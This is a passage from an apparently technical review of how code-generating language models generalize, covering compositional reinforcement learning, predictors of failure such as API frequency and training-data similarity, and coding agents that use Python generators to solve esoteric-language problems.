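Before training, the model solved almost none of the combined problems. After training, its success rate fell only slightly on new combinations of features, but it lost nearly all of its success on hard versions of a single familiar feature. That favours the third view, although the first can also explain it, since the hard variants use speeds and shapes outside the range of the training problems. GPT-5, the strongest model in DELTA's 2025 comparison, showed a similar decline without any such training, from about 80% success on basic problems with several balls to about 10% on medium ones.

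Sun and colleagues suggest that the combinations worked because a programmer can merge two pieces of simulation code without inventing a new strategy. They attribute the failures on new motion to the need for a different kind of solution. In principle, though, a correct simulator handles a repeating path like any other, so the learned programs may have been correct only for typical motion.

Training on single skills doesn't always carry over so well. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on single operations on data structures, such as inserting one item into a tree, and another on sequences of operations. The models had to give the final state of the data, not write code. Training on single operations improved performance little or not at all on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, but training on sequences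 also improved performance on single operations. The gap was widest for tasks whose branches had to merge. Models handled the single steps almost perfectly, but the scores of those trained only on single steps soon fell to near zero as the complete tasks grew larger.

The paper explains the asymmetry with a bound that resembles importance weighting. Let ε be the error rate on single operations, q(c) the frequency of context c (an operation together with its input) in single-operation training, and μ_t(c) its frequency at step t of a sequence without earlier mistakes. Then

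P(failure on a sequence) ≤ C ε, where C = max_c [Σ_t μ_t(c)] / q(c)

If single-operation training matches the contexts in ten-step sequences perfectly, C is 10, and an error rate of 1% limits failures to 10%. But if one context, such as a deletion from a nearly empty tree, makes up 30% of every step and only 3% of training, C is at least 10 × 0.30/0.03 = 100, and the bound allows the model to fail every time. When branches merge, the model can also have to choose between several available operations, which makes C infinite because that choice never arises in single-operation training.

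The two studies conflict less than they seem. Each "single-skill" problem in DELTA already required a complete simulator that combined motion, collisions and timing, whereas a single insertion requires almost no combining. In *Composition-RL* (2026), Xu, Bai and colleagues built harder training problems by combining existing ones. For models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on the combined problems improved reasoning more than training on the originals. Increasing the number of combined parts during training helped further.

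### Can such training leave the base model's support?

DELTA's results bear on a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models matched or beat them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's support limits what the trained model can do, and that training mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already find.

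A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so nearly every program is in its support in the strict sense. "Support" here must therefore mean that a correct program is likely enough to turn up during training.

The usual training method shows why. For each prompt, the model makes a group of attempts, and training adjusts the probability of attempt i according to its advantage,

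A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (s + ε)

where r_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, and the prompt teaches the model nothing. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the problems that would most extend a model's abilities are the ones most likely to have this effect.

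The rise from 0% to 100% that Sun and colleagues reported is the clearest counterexample to the limit as Yue and colleagues stated it. The base model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, but those 12,800 failures don't show that success was impossible. If each attempt had a 1 in 4,000 chance of passing, there would still be about a 4% chance that all of them would fail. But rewarding only complete solutions had failed, so the base model's support in the practical sense did not include them. The reward for passing individual tests gave the model information that it could not get from complete failures.

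*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how to reconcile the two sides. Reinforcement learning may create a new ability without adding new knowledge, by making each step of a composition reliable. Suppose a task has eight steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the task about 0.007% of the time, so all of 128 attempts would almost always fail. If training raises each step to 95%, the model completes the task 66% of the time, even though it has learned no new step.

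Other results fit this account. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to translate commands into actions and questions into database queries, then tested it on new combinations. Compared with fine-tuning on correct answers alone, reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward raised pass@1 on one test from 77.9% to 81.6%, but pass@10 only from 83.3% to 83.4%. On commands that needed longer outputs, pass@1 rose from 11.0% to 18.6%, while pass@10 stayed at 23.8%. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce the right answer in a single sample, but the model found hardly any answers that ten samples from the fine-tuned model would have missed. The fine-tuned models' wrong outputs also contained more of the fragments common in training, much as the transformer in ExeDec's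 test kept choosing operations from a familiar group.

Cai and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. Their own method raised it to 9.8 points above the base models after three rounds. Each round finds the problems that a model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumes reinforcement learning.

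*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) connects these findings to distribution shift. It cites a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already covers the desired outputs well. This is a condition on the density ratio, with the base model's outputs in place of the training data. Rewarding partial success and providing solutions from a teacher are two ways to improve that coverage.

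### Neither sufficient nor necessary

The composition conditions predicted several of these results. Models did badly when a step needed functionality absent from training, accuracy fell as coverage shifted, and training on one task helped with others that shared parts. The conditions also explain why training on sequences helped more than training on single operations. Only sequences show a model how one operation's output becomes the next one's input.

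The conditions predicted other results wrongly or not at all. Direct models scored zero despite training on every pair of lookup tables, so covering the pairs was not sufficient. It was not necessary either, because the model in DELTA solved most combinations of the simulation features even though no training problem combined two of them. The conditions also don't distinguish easy versions of a familiar feature from hard ones, a difference that mattered more in DELTA than whether a combination was new.

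The results about pairs probably conflict partly because the experiments differ in how much of the composition the model can see. A direct model must do several lookups internally and output only the last result. ExeDec's test problems give only inputs and outputs, so the model has to work out which operations to combine. DELTA's prompts describe the simulation's features, and the model can write code for each in turn. A request to remove the negative numbers from a list and sort the rest is closer to DELTA's prompts, since it names both operations and their order. However, the experiments also differ in model size and pre-training, and none of them varies only how much the prompt reveals.

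## Picking out failing inputs in advance

The experiments on missing programs and missing combinations compare success rates for whole groups of programs. A developer who can check only some of a model's programs by hand needs a signal for each request, preferably before anyone runs the code. The signal could be how often the training data contains what the request needs, how similar the request is to a training example, or how confident the model is in its answer. A good signal flags most of the requests that fail and few of those that succeed.

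### How often a function appears in training

Programs use cloud services such as Amazon's and Microsoft's by calling functions from the companies' libraries. Some of these functions are common in public code and others are rare. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, used this variation to build CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks. Each prompt connects to a service, describes the next step in a comment and stops just before the function call. The researchers counted how often each function's name occurs in relevant files of The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. A model's call counts as valid if it names the right function and passes arguments that the function accepts, even if their values are wrong.

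The paper gives percentages for GPT-4o, from which one can work out the number of tasks in each group:

| Occurrences in public code | Tasks | Valid calls | Failures | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 (high) | 205 | 192 | 13 | 93.66% |
| 11 to 100 (medium) | 150 | 118 | 32 | 78.67% |
| 10 or fewer (low) | 267 | 103 | 164 | 38.58% |

A rule that flags every low-frequency function catches 164 of the 209 failures (78%), but it also flags 103 valid calls. It classifies 76% of the tasks correctly, compared with 66% for assuming that every call is valid. Using the three groups as a score gives an AUC (the chance that a random success ranks above a random failure) of about 0.79. Any extra complexity in rare functions probably explains little of the difference, because Jain and colleagues tried to spread the number of required arguments evenly within each group.

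The rule would catch a smaller share of failures in ordinary use than on CloudAPIBench, which deliberately includes many rare functions. Suppose 90% of a firm's calls are to high-frequency functions, 8% to medium-frequency ones and 2% to low-frequency ones. At GPT-4o's failure rates, 61% of the calls the rule flagged would still fail, but those would be only 14% of all failures. Most failures would come from common functions, which rarely fail but make up nearly all the calls.

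The best cut-off also depends on the model. DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, which is much smaller than GPT-4o, made valid calls to 79% of high-frequency functions, about the same share as GPT-4o did for medium-frequency ones. If a developer flags only low-frequency functions for the smaller model, 253 of the 267 flags are correct, but the rule misses 159 other failures.

Some failures are easy to catch without knowing anything about the training data. Of GPT-4o's 164 invalid calls to low-frequency functions, 87 (53%) named a function that doesn't exist. Checking each call against a complete list of the library's functions would catch all 87 with no false alarms.

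Functions that belong to a private project are an extreme case, since public training data doesn't contain them. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with up to 13 billion parameters on 100 calls to outside libraries and 100 calls to a project's own functions, all taken from code inside Huawei. On average, the models got 12.75% of the library calls and 85.25% of the project-specific calls wrong. Flagging every project-specific call in this sample would catch 87% of the failures, and 85% of the flags would be right.

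These two groups differ in more than rarity, because the prompt may also leave out project details the model needs. In one public Java project, for example, the code has to check whether a simulated character will react to something. CodeLlama-7B called getReact, which follows Java's usual naming pattern, but the project's programmers had named the function willReact. The model could have found that name only in the project's files.

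Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may know more of the rare functions, but the public code they were trained on can't include the functions of a private project or of a library released after their training.

### Distance to the nearest training example

Counting works for a function with a fixed name, but most requests have no single item to count. The local version of the first view suggests measuring the distance from a request to the nearest training example instead. Mastropaolo, Cooper and colleagues (2022) did this in *Using Transfer Learning for Code-Related Tasks* for T5, a language model they trained on Java. They used edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, and correlated it with the model's success.

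| Task | Correlation of distance with success | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in a short method | −0.15 | 2% |
| Fix a bug in a longer method | −0.05 | 0.3% |
| Insert a realistic bug | 0.21 | 4% |
| Write the check in a test (names replaced by placeholders) | −0.21 | 4% |
| Write the check in a test (original code) | −0.21 | 4% |
| Describe a method in English | −0.38 | 14% |

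A negative correlation means that the model did worse further from its training data. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in success that a straight-line relationship with distance explains. For the strongest correlation, (−0.38)² is 0.144, so distance explains about 14% of the variance. In that task the model writes English, not code. On the tasks that produce code, distance explains at most about 4%, and for inserting bugs the model did better further from its training data.

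Converting the correlation of −0.21 into an AUC makes it easier to compare with the result for rare functions. T5 got about 69% of the checks in the original code right. At that success rate, the correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63, assuming the distances are roughly bell-shaped and equally spread among successes and failures.

The study probably underestimates how well distance can predict failure. Mastropaolo and colleagues compared each test input with a random sample of the training data, sized for a 5% margin of error at 95% confidence. By the usual formula, that is about 384 examples out of tens of thousands or more. The nearest example in the sample is usually not the nearest in the full training set, and this error weakens the correlation. However, edit distance tends to be larger for longer programs, so some of the correlation may reflect length.

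In one study, models solved far more of the problems most similar to their training data than of the least similar. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public training collections for programs that resemble the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. They scored similarity by both text and syntax and kept the higher score. StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 72% of the most similar tenth of MBPP problems and 22% of the least similar tenth. On HumanEval, it solved 75% and 31%. Two other models solved more than half of the most similar tenth on HumanEval and none of the least similar.

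A gap of 50 points sounds incompatible with correlations of about 0.2, but it isn't. If similarity is bell-shaped, the average of the top tenth is about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and the average of the bottom tenth is equally far below. If success rises in a straight line with similarity, then

gap ≈ 2 × 1.755 × r × √(p(1 − p))

where r is the correlation and p is the overall success rate. StarCoderBase solved 41.6% of MBPP, so a gap of 0.50 implies a correlation of only about 0.29. Similarity would then explain about 8% of the variance, with an AUC of about 0.67. Most problems are in the middle, where similarity says little. If a developer flagged the least similar tenth of the 500 problems, 39 of the 50 flags would be right, but they would catch only 13% of the model's 292 failures.

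StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions had matches in its training data, and 33.8% of the rest. The matched problems might just have been easier, so Riddell and colleagues also tested CodeGen-NL, whose training data had matches for only two of the 104. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole. The 104 problems therefore weren't easier in general, which is good evidence that exposure to the solutions helped StarCoderBase.

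Even so, StarCoderBase failed some problems after training on ten or more programs similar to the solution. One problem was to find "the closest smaller number than n", which is n − 1. Programs that return n − 1 are common, but the model wrote something more complicated, perhaps because those programs rarely come with that description. Similarity scores can also miss a decisive difference. A training program that counts the numbers at or below zero received the maximum similarity score of 100 when compared with a solution that counts the numbers at or above zero.

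A user could not apply this method in advance, because it searches for the reference solution, which the user doesn't have. One alternative is to search the training code for the program the model has just written. Ciniselli, Pascarella and Bavota (2022) did this in *To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions* for a T5 model that fills in missing blocks of Java. About 10% of its completions contained exact copies of training code, and correct completions were more likely to contain copies than wrong ones. But almost no completions of four lines or more contained copies, so this signal is of little use for longer programs.

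Another way to test similarity is to remove the closest training examples and see whether performance falls. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 20,000 synthetic programs that use ndonnx, a Python library too new for the models to know well. They then removed about 8% of the programs, choosing those that were most similar to the test tasks or that used exactly the same set of functions as one of them. For comparison, they removed the same number at random. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, pass@1 was 46.63% after the targeted removal and 46.75% after the random one. Across two models, the differences were at most 0.18 points for pass@1 and 0.62 for pass@5, about what repeated training runs could produce by chance.

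This doesn't contradict Riddell and colleagues, who compared problems with and without near-copies in the training data. Few of the synthetic programs were near-copies of a test solution, and the remaining 92% probably included many uses of each function. The result suggests the models didn't need a close match to the whole task as long as the training data covered the library.

### Detectors from image recognition

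Researchers in image recognition have built detectors that score how much an input differs from the training data. In *CodeS*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested four of these detectors on models that classify programs by the problem they solve. The simplest treats a low probability for the model's top answer as a sign of shift. ODIN is more elaborate but also works from the model's output. The table shows results for 75 Python problems and one type of network. The AUC here measures how well a detector separates shifted programs from ordinary ones, not failures from successes.

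| Shift | Accuracy on ordinary programs | Accuracy on shifted programs | AUC of top probability | AUC of ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.9% | 97.0% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| New programmers | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Later programs | 97.5% | 92.6% | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Unusual tokens | 97.5% | 61.0% | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Unusual syntax trees | 97.0% | 71.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

ODIN was best at recognizing new programmers, a shift that did the model no measurable harm. A developer who relied on it would have checked many programs that the model had classified correctly. The top probability had the opposite pattern, staying near chance when a shift was harmless and rising when accuracy fell. Over all 13 comparisons in the paper, on three sets of programs, its AUC has a correlation of about 0.96 with the loss of accuracy. (This leaves out the shift to new problems, where the right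 answer was not among the model's options.)

A correlation that high makes the top probability useful for estimating how accurate the model will be on a batch of new programs. It doesn't identify which programs in the batch the model gets wrong, and Hu and colleagues didn't test whether it could.

In *CodeS+*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) later added shifts in program complexity and found that detectors from other fields still don't carry over to code. Hu and colleagues also describe an earlier study of shifts between projects, programmers and time periods, which found that uncertainty measures from image recognition are only partly suitable for completing and summarizing code.

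### The model's own confidence

A code generator gives each token a probability as it writes, so its confidence can be measured as soon as there is a draft. The result depends on how the probabilities are combined. Suppose a model writes a 20-token program, giving 19 tokens a probability of 0.99 and one, the name of a function, a probability of 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.95, which hides the doubtful token. The geometric mean (the 20th root of the product) is 0.91, and the minimum is 0.2.

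*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes confidence scores based on the least probable tokens. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that the lowest token probability tends to be better calibrated than the probability of the whole program. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Miscalibration is usually measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For SQL database queries, this gap exceeded 0.70 for several confidence measures. A model that is 90% confident but right only 20% of the time has a gap of 0.70.

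Good calibration isn't enough to pick out failures. If a model passes 40% of its tasks and has a confidence of 0.4 on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5.

Jain and colleagues used a model's confidence to decide when it should consult the documentation. They measured confidence as the lowest probability of any token in the function's name, leaving out the arguments, where several values may be equally right. If confidence was below 0.8 or the function wasn't in the library's index, their system flagged the draft, retrieved documentation and let the model try again. The table compares the share of drafts flagged with the share of calls that failed without documentation.

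| Model | High frequency: flagged / failed | Medium frequency: flagged / failed | Low frequency: flagged / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% / 6% | 9% / 21% | 51% / 61% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 20% / 10% | 31% / 30% | 60% / 65% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 15% / 12% | 29% / 31% | 66% / 68% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 21% / 11% | 43% / 43% | 70% / 75% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 21% / 12% | 45% / 47% | 74% / 88% |

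The number of flags closely tracks the number of failures across frequency groups, although the system had no information about frequency. But the flagged calls aren't necessarily the ones that failed. Among low-frequency functions, GPT-4o had 135 flagged drafts and 164 failures, so the system missed at least 29 failures, and possibly many more.

The flags were still accurate enough to be useful. When GPT-4o was given documentation only for flagged drafts, its share of valid calls rose from 66.4% to 74.6%. When it had to use the retrieved documentation on every task, the share fell to 51.5%. The retriever found the right documentation only half the time, and irrelevant documentation led GPT-4o to get calls wrong that it had previously got right. False alarms can therefore cause new failures as well as waste time.

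Another approach is to sample several programs and measure how much they disagree, for example by calculating the entropy of their answers. If eight of ten samples give one answer and the other two each give a different one, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.64. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapted such measures from ordinary text to code and found a strong negative correlation between uncertainty and correctness.

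Sampling multiplies the computation needed, according to *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026). Asking a model how sure it is takes less computation, but the answer may reflect habits of language more than real uncertainty. Most of this research defines success as working code, so a high score doesn't mean a program is secure.

Measures of confidence can't catch an error that a model makes consistently. Six models all treated the nested-bracket problem as the standard one, and they may well have been confident in their answers. If each model repeated its mistake, resampling wouldn't reveal it. Confidence may also mostly identify hard prompts, like the predictors that Campos and colleagues tested.

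### Facts that a model can't work out

Frequency predicted failures on cloud functions with an AUC of 0.79, better than similarity predicted failures on whole programs (roughly 0.63 and 0.67). Part of the difference arises because CloudAPIBench includes many very rare and many very common functions by design. Another possible reason is that frequency predicts failure best for arbitrary facts, such as names and argument lists, which a model can't work out from anything else it knows. A model can often work out the logic of a new program from familiar parts, so the rarity of the whole program should matter less. This explanation is inferred from separate experiments, none of which tested it directly.

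A function's name can be an arbitrary fact, as one of CodeGemma-7B's errors shows. Given a comment about getting the "latest upgrade details" of a "compose deployment", the model called get_latest_upgrade_details. That name is sensible, but the real function is get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress.

If missing facts cause such failures, supplying those facts should prevent most of them. Jain and colleagues tried this with StarCoder2-3B. Without documentation, 41.8% of its calls were valid. Adding only the function's name to the prompt raised this to 52.7%, and adding the name and the list of arguments raised it to 86.8%, leaving 82 invalid calls. Even if all 82 involved low-frequency functions, the model would have made valid calls to 69% of those functions, up from 12%.

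The experiments of Zhang and colleagues are also consistent with this, since fine-tuning on one new library didn't help with another. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 23.4% of the ndonnx tasks before fine-tuning, 23.6% after fine-tuning on programs that use numba-cuda, and 48.0% after fine-tuning on programs that use ndonnx. The two libraries' tasks had a similar format, so the improvement probably came from knowledge of ndonnx rather than general skill at such tasks. Chang and colleagues' random lookup tables are the purest case, because each entry is an arbitrary fact. Their models stayed at chance whenever an entry was missing from training.

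Other results show that missing facts are only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave three small models the descriptions and argument lists of every function that each ndonnx task required. The share of library calls to functions that don't exist fell from 26% to 2%, but the average pass@1 rose only from 20% to 40%. The models still used fewer than half of the required functions. In one case, the model skipped converting data into an ndonnx array, although the prompt included the function for this and stated that at least one input to the multiplication function had to be such an array.

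A defender of the explanation can reply that these tasks need several calls, so small error rates add up. If errors are independent, a model that gets about 87% of calls right, as StarCoder2-3B does with documentation, would complete a five-call task only about half the time. But fine-tuning on examples raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's pass@1 on ndonnx to 48%, while documentation raised it only to 38%. The model must have learned something from the examples about using the functions together that it didn't learn from the documentation.

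The kind of exposure also matters. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the library's source code, which defines every function and lists its arguments, but these models scored lower than the originals. A useful frequency count should therefore focus on how often programs use a function, whereas Jain and colleagues' count combined uses with definitions.

The MBPP results are the main evidence against the second half of the explanation. Most of those problems need ordinary logic and no obscure library, yet StarCoderBase solved far more of them when its training data contained the solution. This may be because older models were poor at combining operations and relied on memorized programs instead. If so, the gap should be smaller for current models, which someone could check with any strong model whose training data is public.

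Two further experiments could refute the explanation. In the first, programmers would rate how easily they could guess each rare function's name and arguments from the comment. For example, send_dtmf_tones is easy to guess from "Send DTMF tones to the current call". If models failed as often on rare functions like this as on those with unpredictable names, arbitrariness would not be the cause. The second would use problems that need no library knowledge and take the same number of steps, but whose solutions differ in how often they occur in training. If frequency predicted these failures of logic as accurately as it predicts failures from missing facts about cloud functions, that would also count against the explanation.

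## Unfamiliar languages and models that can run code

Posing the same task in Python and in a rare language helps separate the effect of the task's difficulty from the effect of scarce training data. A 2026 study did this with 80 problems, and the models it tested solved almost none of them in the rare languages. Another 2026 study gave coding agents the same problems in four of those languages, and the best agent solved almost all of them.

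### Eighty problems in five rare languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes. A Brainfuck program is a string of single-character commands that change numbers on a tape. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters through which execution can move in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has functions but no variables, and Shakespeare programs read like plays.

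The problems are split into four difficulty levels, with 20 problems in each. They range from easy tasks like adding two numbers to extra-hard ones like finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program had to pass six tests, and every prompt included documentation for the language.

GPT-5.4 (at its highest reasoning setting, "xhigh") and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 each missed one problem per language. In the rare languages, the best score with any of five prompting methods was 9 out of 80 (11.2%), by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. No model solved any problem above the easy level in these languages, even with eight attempts.

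Sharma and Chopra report that adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Their table of scores implies a gain of only 0.25 points, from 26 solutions in 2,000 tries to 31. According to their list, the examples were solutions to three of the 80 test problems, although they say elsewhere that the examples didn't reveal any of the test solutions. If the list is right, a model could have scored 3 out of 80 by copying, yet the models scored lower than that in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and language. Scores this low suggest a problem with the set-up as well as with the models.

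The evidence that these languages are rare comes from counting GitHub repositories tagged with each language's name:

| Language | Tagged repositories | Times fewer than Python | Best score by prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 1 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 338 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 5,477 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 7,960 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 27,384 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 62,236 | 2.5% |

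Scores are far higher in Python than in any of the five rare languages, but among those five they barely correlate with the counts (rank correlation 0.1). This doesn't support an effect of rarity, but with only five languages and scores this close to zero, it is weak evidence against one.

Sharma and Chopra see a clearer pattern in the kinds of error. GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were mostly syntactically valid but often gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they could run. They connect this to scarcity, but Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace, where every attempt failed before running.

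They also argue that difficulty alone can't explain the low scores, because AI systems have solved olympiad-level mathematics problems. But a model can be good at mathematics and still lose its place in thousands of nearly identical symbols. They accept that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as training models by varying amounts on an invented language.

### The same problems with a shell

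Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems to six coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent had a shell and a folder that kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run any number of test programs and submit up to three answers per problem. Each submission returned the number of hidden tests passed, out of six, but not the tests themselves.

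| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

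Luck explains little of this spread. The researchers repeated every combination of agent and language twice more, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two.

Rarity doesn't explain the differences between languages here either. Brainfuck is the most common of the four, but the agents scored lowest on it, averaging 35%, compared with 84% on Whitespace and about 48% on each of the other two. Sharma and colleagues found Brainfuck to be 338 times rarer than Python when they counted repositories and about 100,000 times rarer when they counted files, so the size of the density ratio depends heavily on what one counts.

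### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the code in the rare language, instead of writing that code directly. This method is called metaprogramming.

Adding two numbers in Brainfuck shows why this helps. The command > moves one cell to the right along the tape, and < moves one cell to the left. The commands + and - change the current cell by one, a comma reads a character into it, and a full stop prints it as a character. Commands in square brackets repeat until the current cell is zero at the end of a round. A model's first attempt at the problem, in an example from Sharma and Chopra, was

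```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

This program reads one character into each of two cells, adds the second cell's value to the first, one unit at a time, and prints the result. On the input "5 7", it reads the character "5", whose code is 53, and then the space, whose code is 32. The total is 85, so the program prints "U", the character with that code, instead of 12. A correct program has to skip the space, turn characters into digits, handle minus signs and carrying, and turn the answer back into characters. It also has to keep track of which cell it is on.

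A Python program can do the counting. Here is a minimal version of the idea:

```
def go(a, b):
    return ">" * (b - a) + "<" * (a - b)

def move(a, b):
    return "[-" + go(a, b) + "+" + go(b, a) + "]"
```

Python treats a negative number of repetitions as zero, so go(a, b) produces just the arrows that lead from cell a to cell b. If the program is on cell 1, move(1, 0) produces [-<+>], which does the same as the loop above, and move(1, 9) produces eight arrows in each direction. The model no longer has to count them, and if it rearranges the tape, Python produces the new arrows.

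Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three programs directly in Brainfuck. Its first attempt at adding two numbers, also written directly, was 1,884 characters long and failed. It then wrote a Python library that generated Brainfuck code, with functions for moving, copying and comparing values and for decimal arithmetic. The library produced a 24,500-character program that passed every test, and Opus kept using the library for later problems. Nothing in the prompt suggested this method.

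To test whether metaprogramming caused the high scores, Sharma and colleagues banned it. On Brainfuck, the number of problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. The ban also removed the shell that agents normally use to run the interpreter, so some of the drop may be due to less testing. Python was not essential. When the models had to write their generators in JavaScript, Opus solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. In Rust, Opus solved 55 and GPT-5.4 solved 79.

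The researchers then tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. One version of the prompt described the strategy in words. Another added a small library of helper code, taken mainly from Opus's work but containing no solutions to the test problems. The table shows problems solved out of 80.

| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and library | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and library |
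|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made little difference, so Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini mainly lacked working tools rather than the idea of making them. Haiku couldn't use the tools even when it had them. It also gained nothing from more interpreter runs, whereas Opus solved more problems in both languages as the limit on runs rose.

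Metaprogramming may also explain why Whitespace went from the lowest score to the highest. Sharma and Chopra found that models kept adding visible text to their Whitespace programs, even when told not to. A Python program can print exactly the right spaces and tabs, and Opus wrote such a generator before attempting its first Whitespace problem. But the evidence conflicts. According to the agent paper's appendix, Whitespace programs have to come from a generator, while Sharma and colleagues say in their online summary that banning generators barely affected Whitespace scores.

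### What changed between the two studies

GPT-5.4 gives the clearest comparison. Its best Brainfuck score was 5 out of 80 with prompting and 79 out of 80 as an agent, so its failure rate fell from 94% to 1%. The language was equally rare both times, and the model had presumably seen the same training data. Scarce training data therefore doesn't fix what a model can do once it has tools. (Kimi K2.5 also appears in both studies, but the agent study lists its identifier as "kimi-k2-thinking", so the two versions may differ.)

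Several things changed at once, so the comparison can't show which one was responsible. Extra attempts alone probably weren't enough, since eight independent attempts raised GPT-5.4's success in Befunge-98 only from 5.0% to 8.8%. A few rounds of feedback probably weren't enough either. The 11.2% score came from a prompting method that ran the model's program and showed it the inputs, expected outputs and errors for up to five rounds of revision, which is more information about the tests than the agents received.

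Models sometimes did poorly even with access to an interpreter. The project page for the first version of *EsoLang-Bench* reports that coding agents with interpreters scored about twice as high as models that were only prompted, but the best agent reached only 13.8% on Brainfuck.

Even without a generator, GPT-5.4 did much better in the agent study than it had with prompting. It solved 29 Brainfuck problems, and only 20 are easy, so at least nine were harder. With prompting, it had solved none of the harder ones. Something besides metaprogramming must have helped, perhaps the larger budget or the different instructions. The agents had a Brainfuck reference card with a warning that digits arrive as character codes, the fact overlooked in the "5 7" example.

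Errors in the original materials may also have contributed. A sample Shakespeare solution in Sharma and Chopra's paper contains the line "You are 72", which the agents' reference card lists as invalid. If the prompts contained similar mistakes, the scores from prompting understate what the models could do.

### How the three views explain the results

Defenders of the first view can reply that the agents turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. The training data contain very little Brainfuck but plenty of Python, and the agents wrote Python. On this reading, the relevant density is that of the program the model writes, not the language the user asks for. Opus scored lower when it had to use Rust, which fits this reading, although GPT-5.4 had no such drop.

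The reply explains why a generator helps, but it makes the view less useful for predicting failure, because a forecaster would have to know in advance whether a model will find a way to use familiar code. Good performance in Python doesn't show whether it will. All six agents scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are in Python, but their means in the rare languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. The agents also still needed to understand Brainfuck, because a generator that emits the wrong commands is useless.

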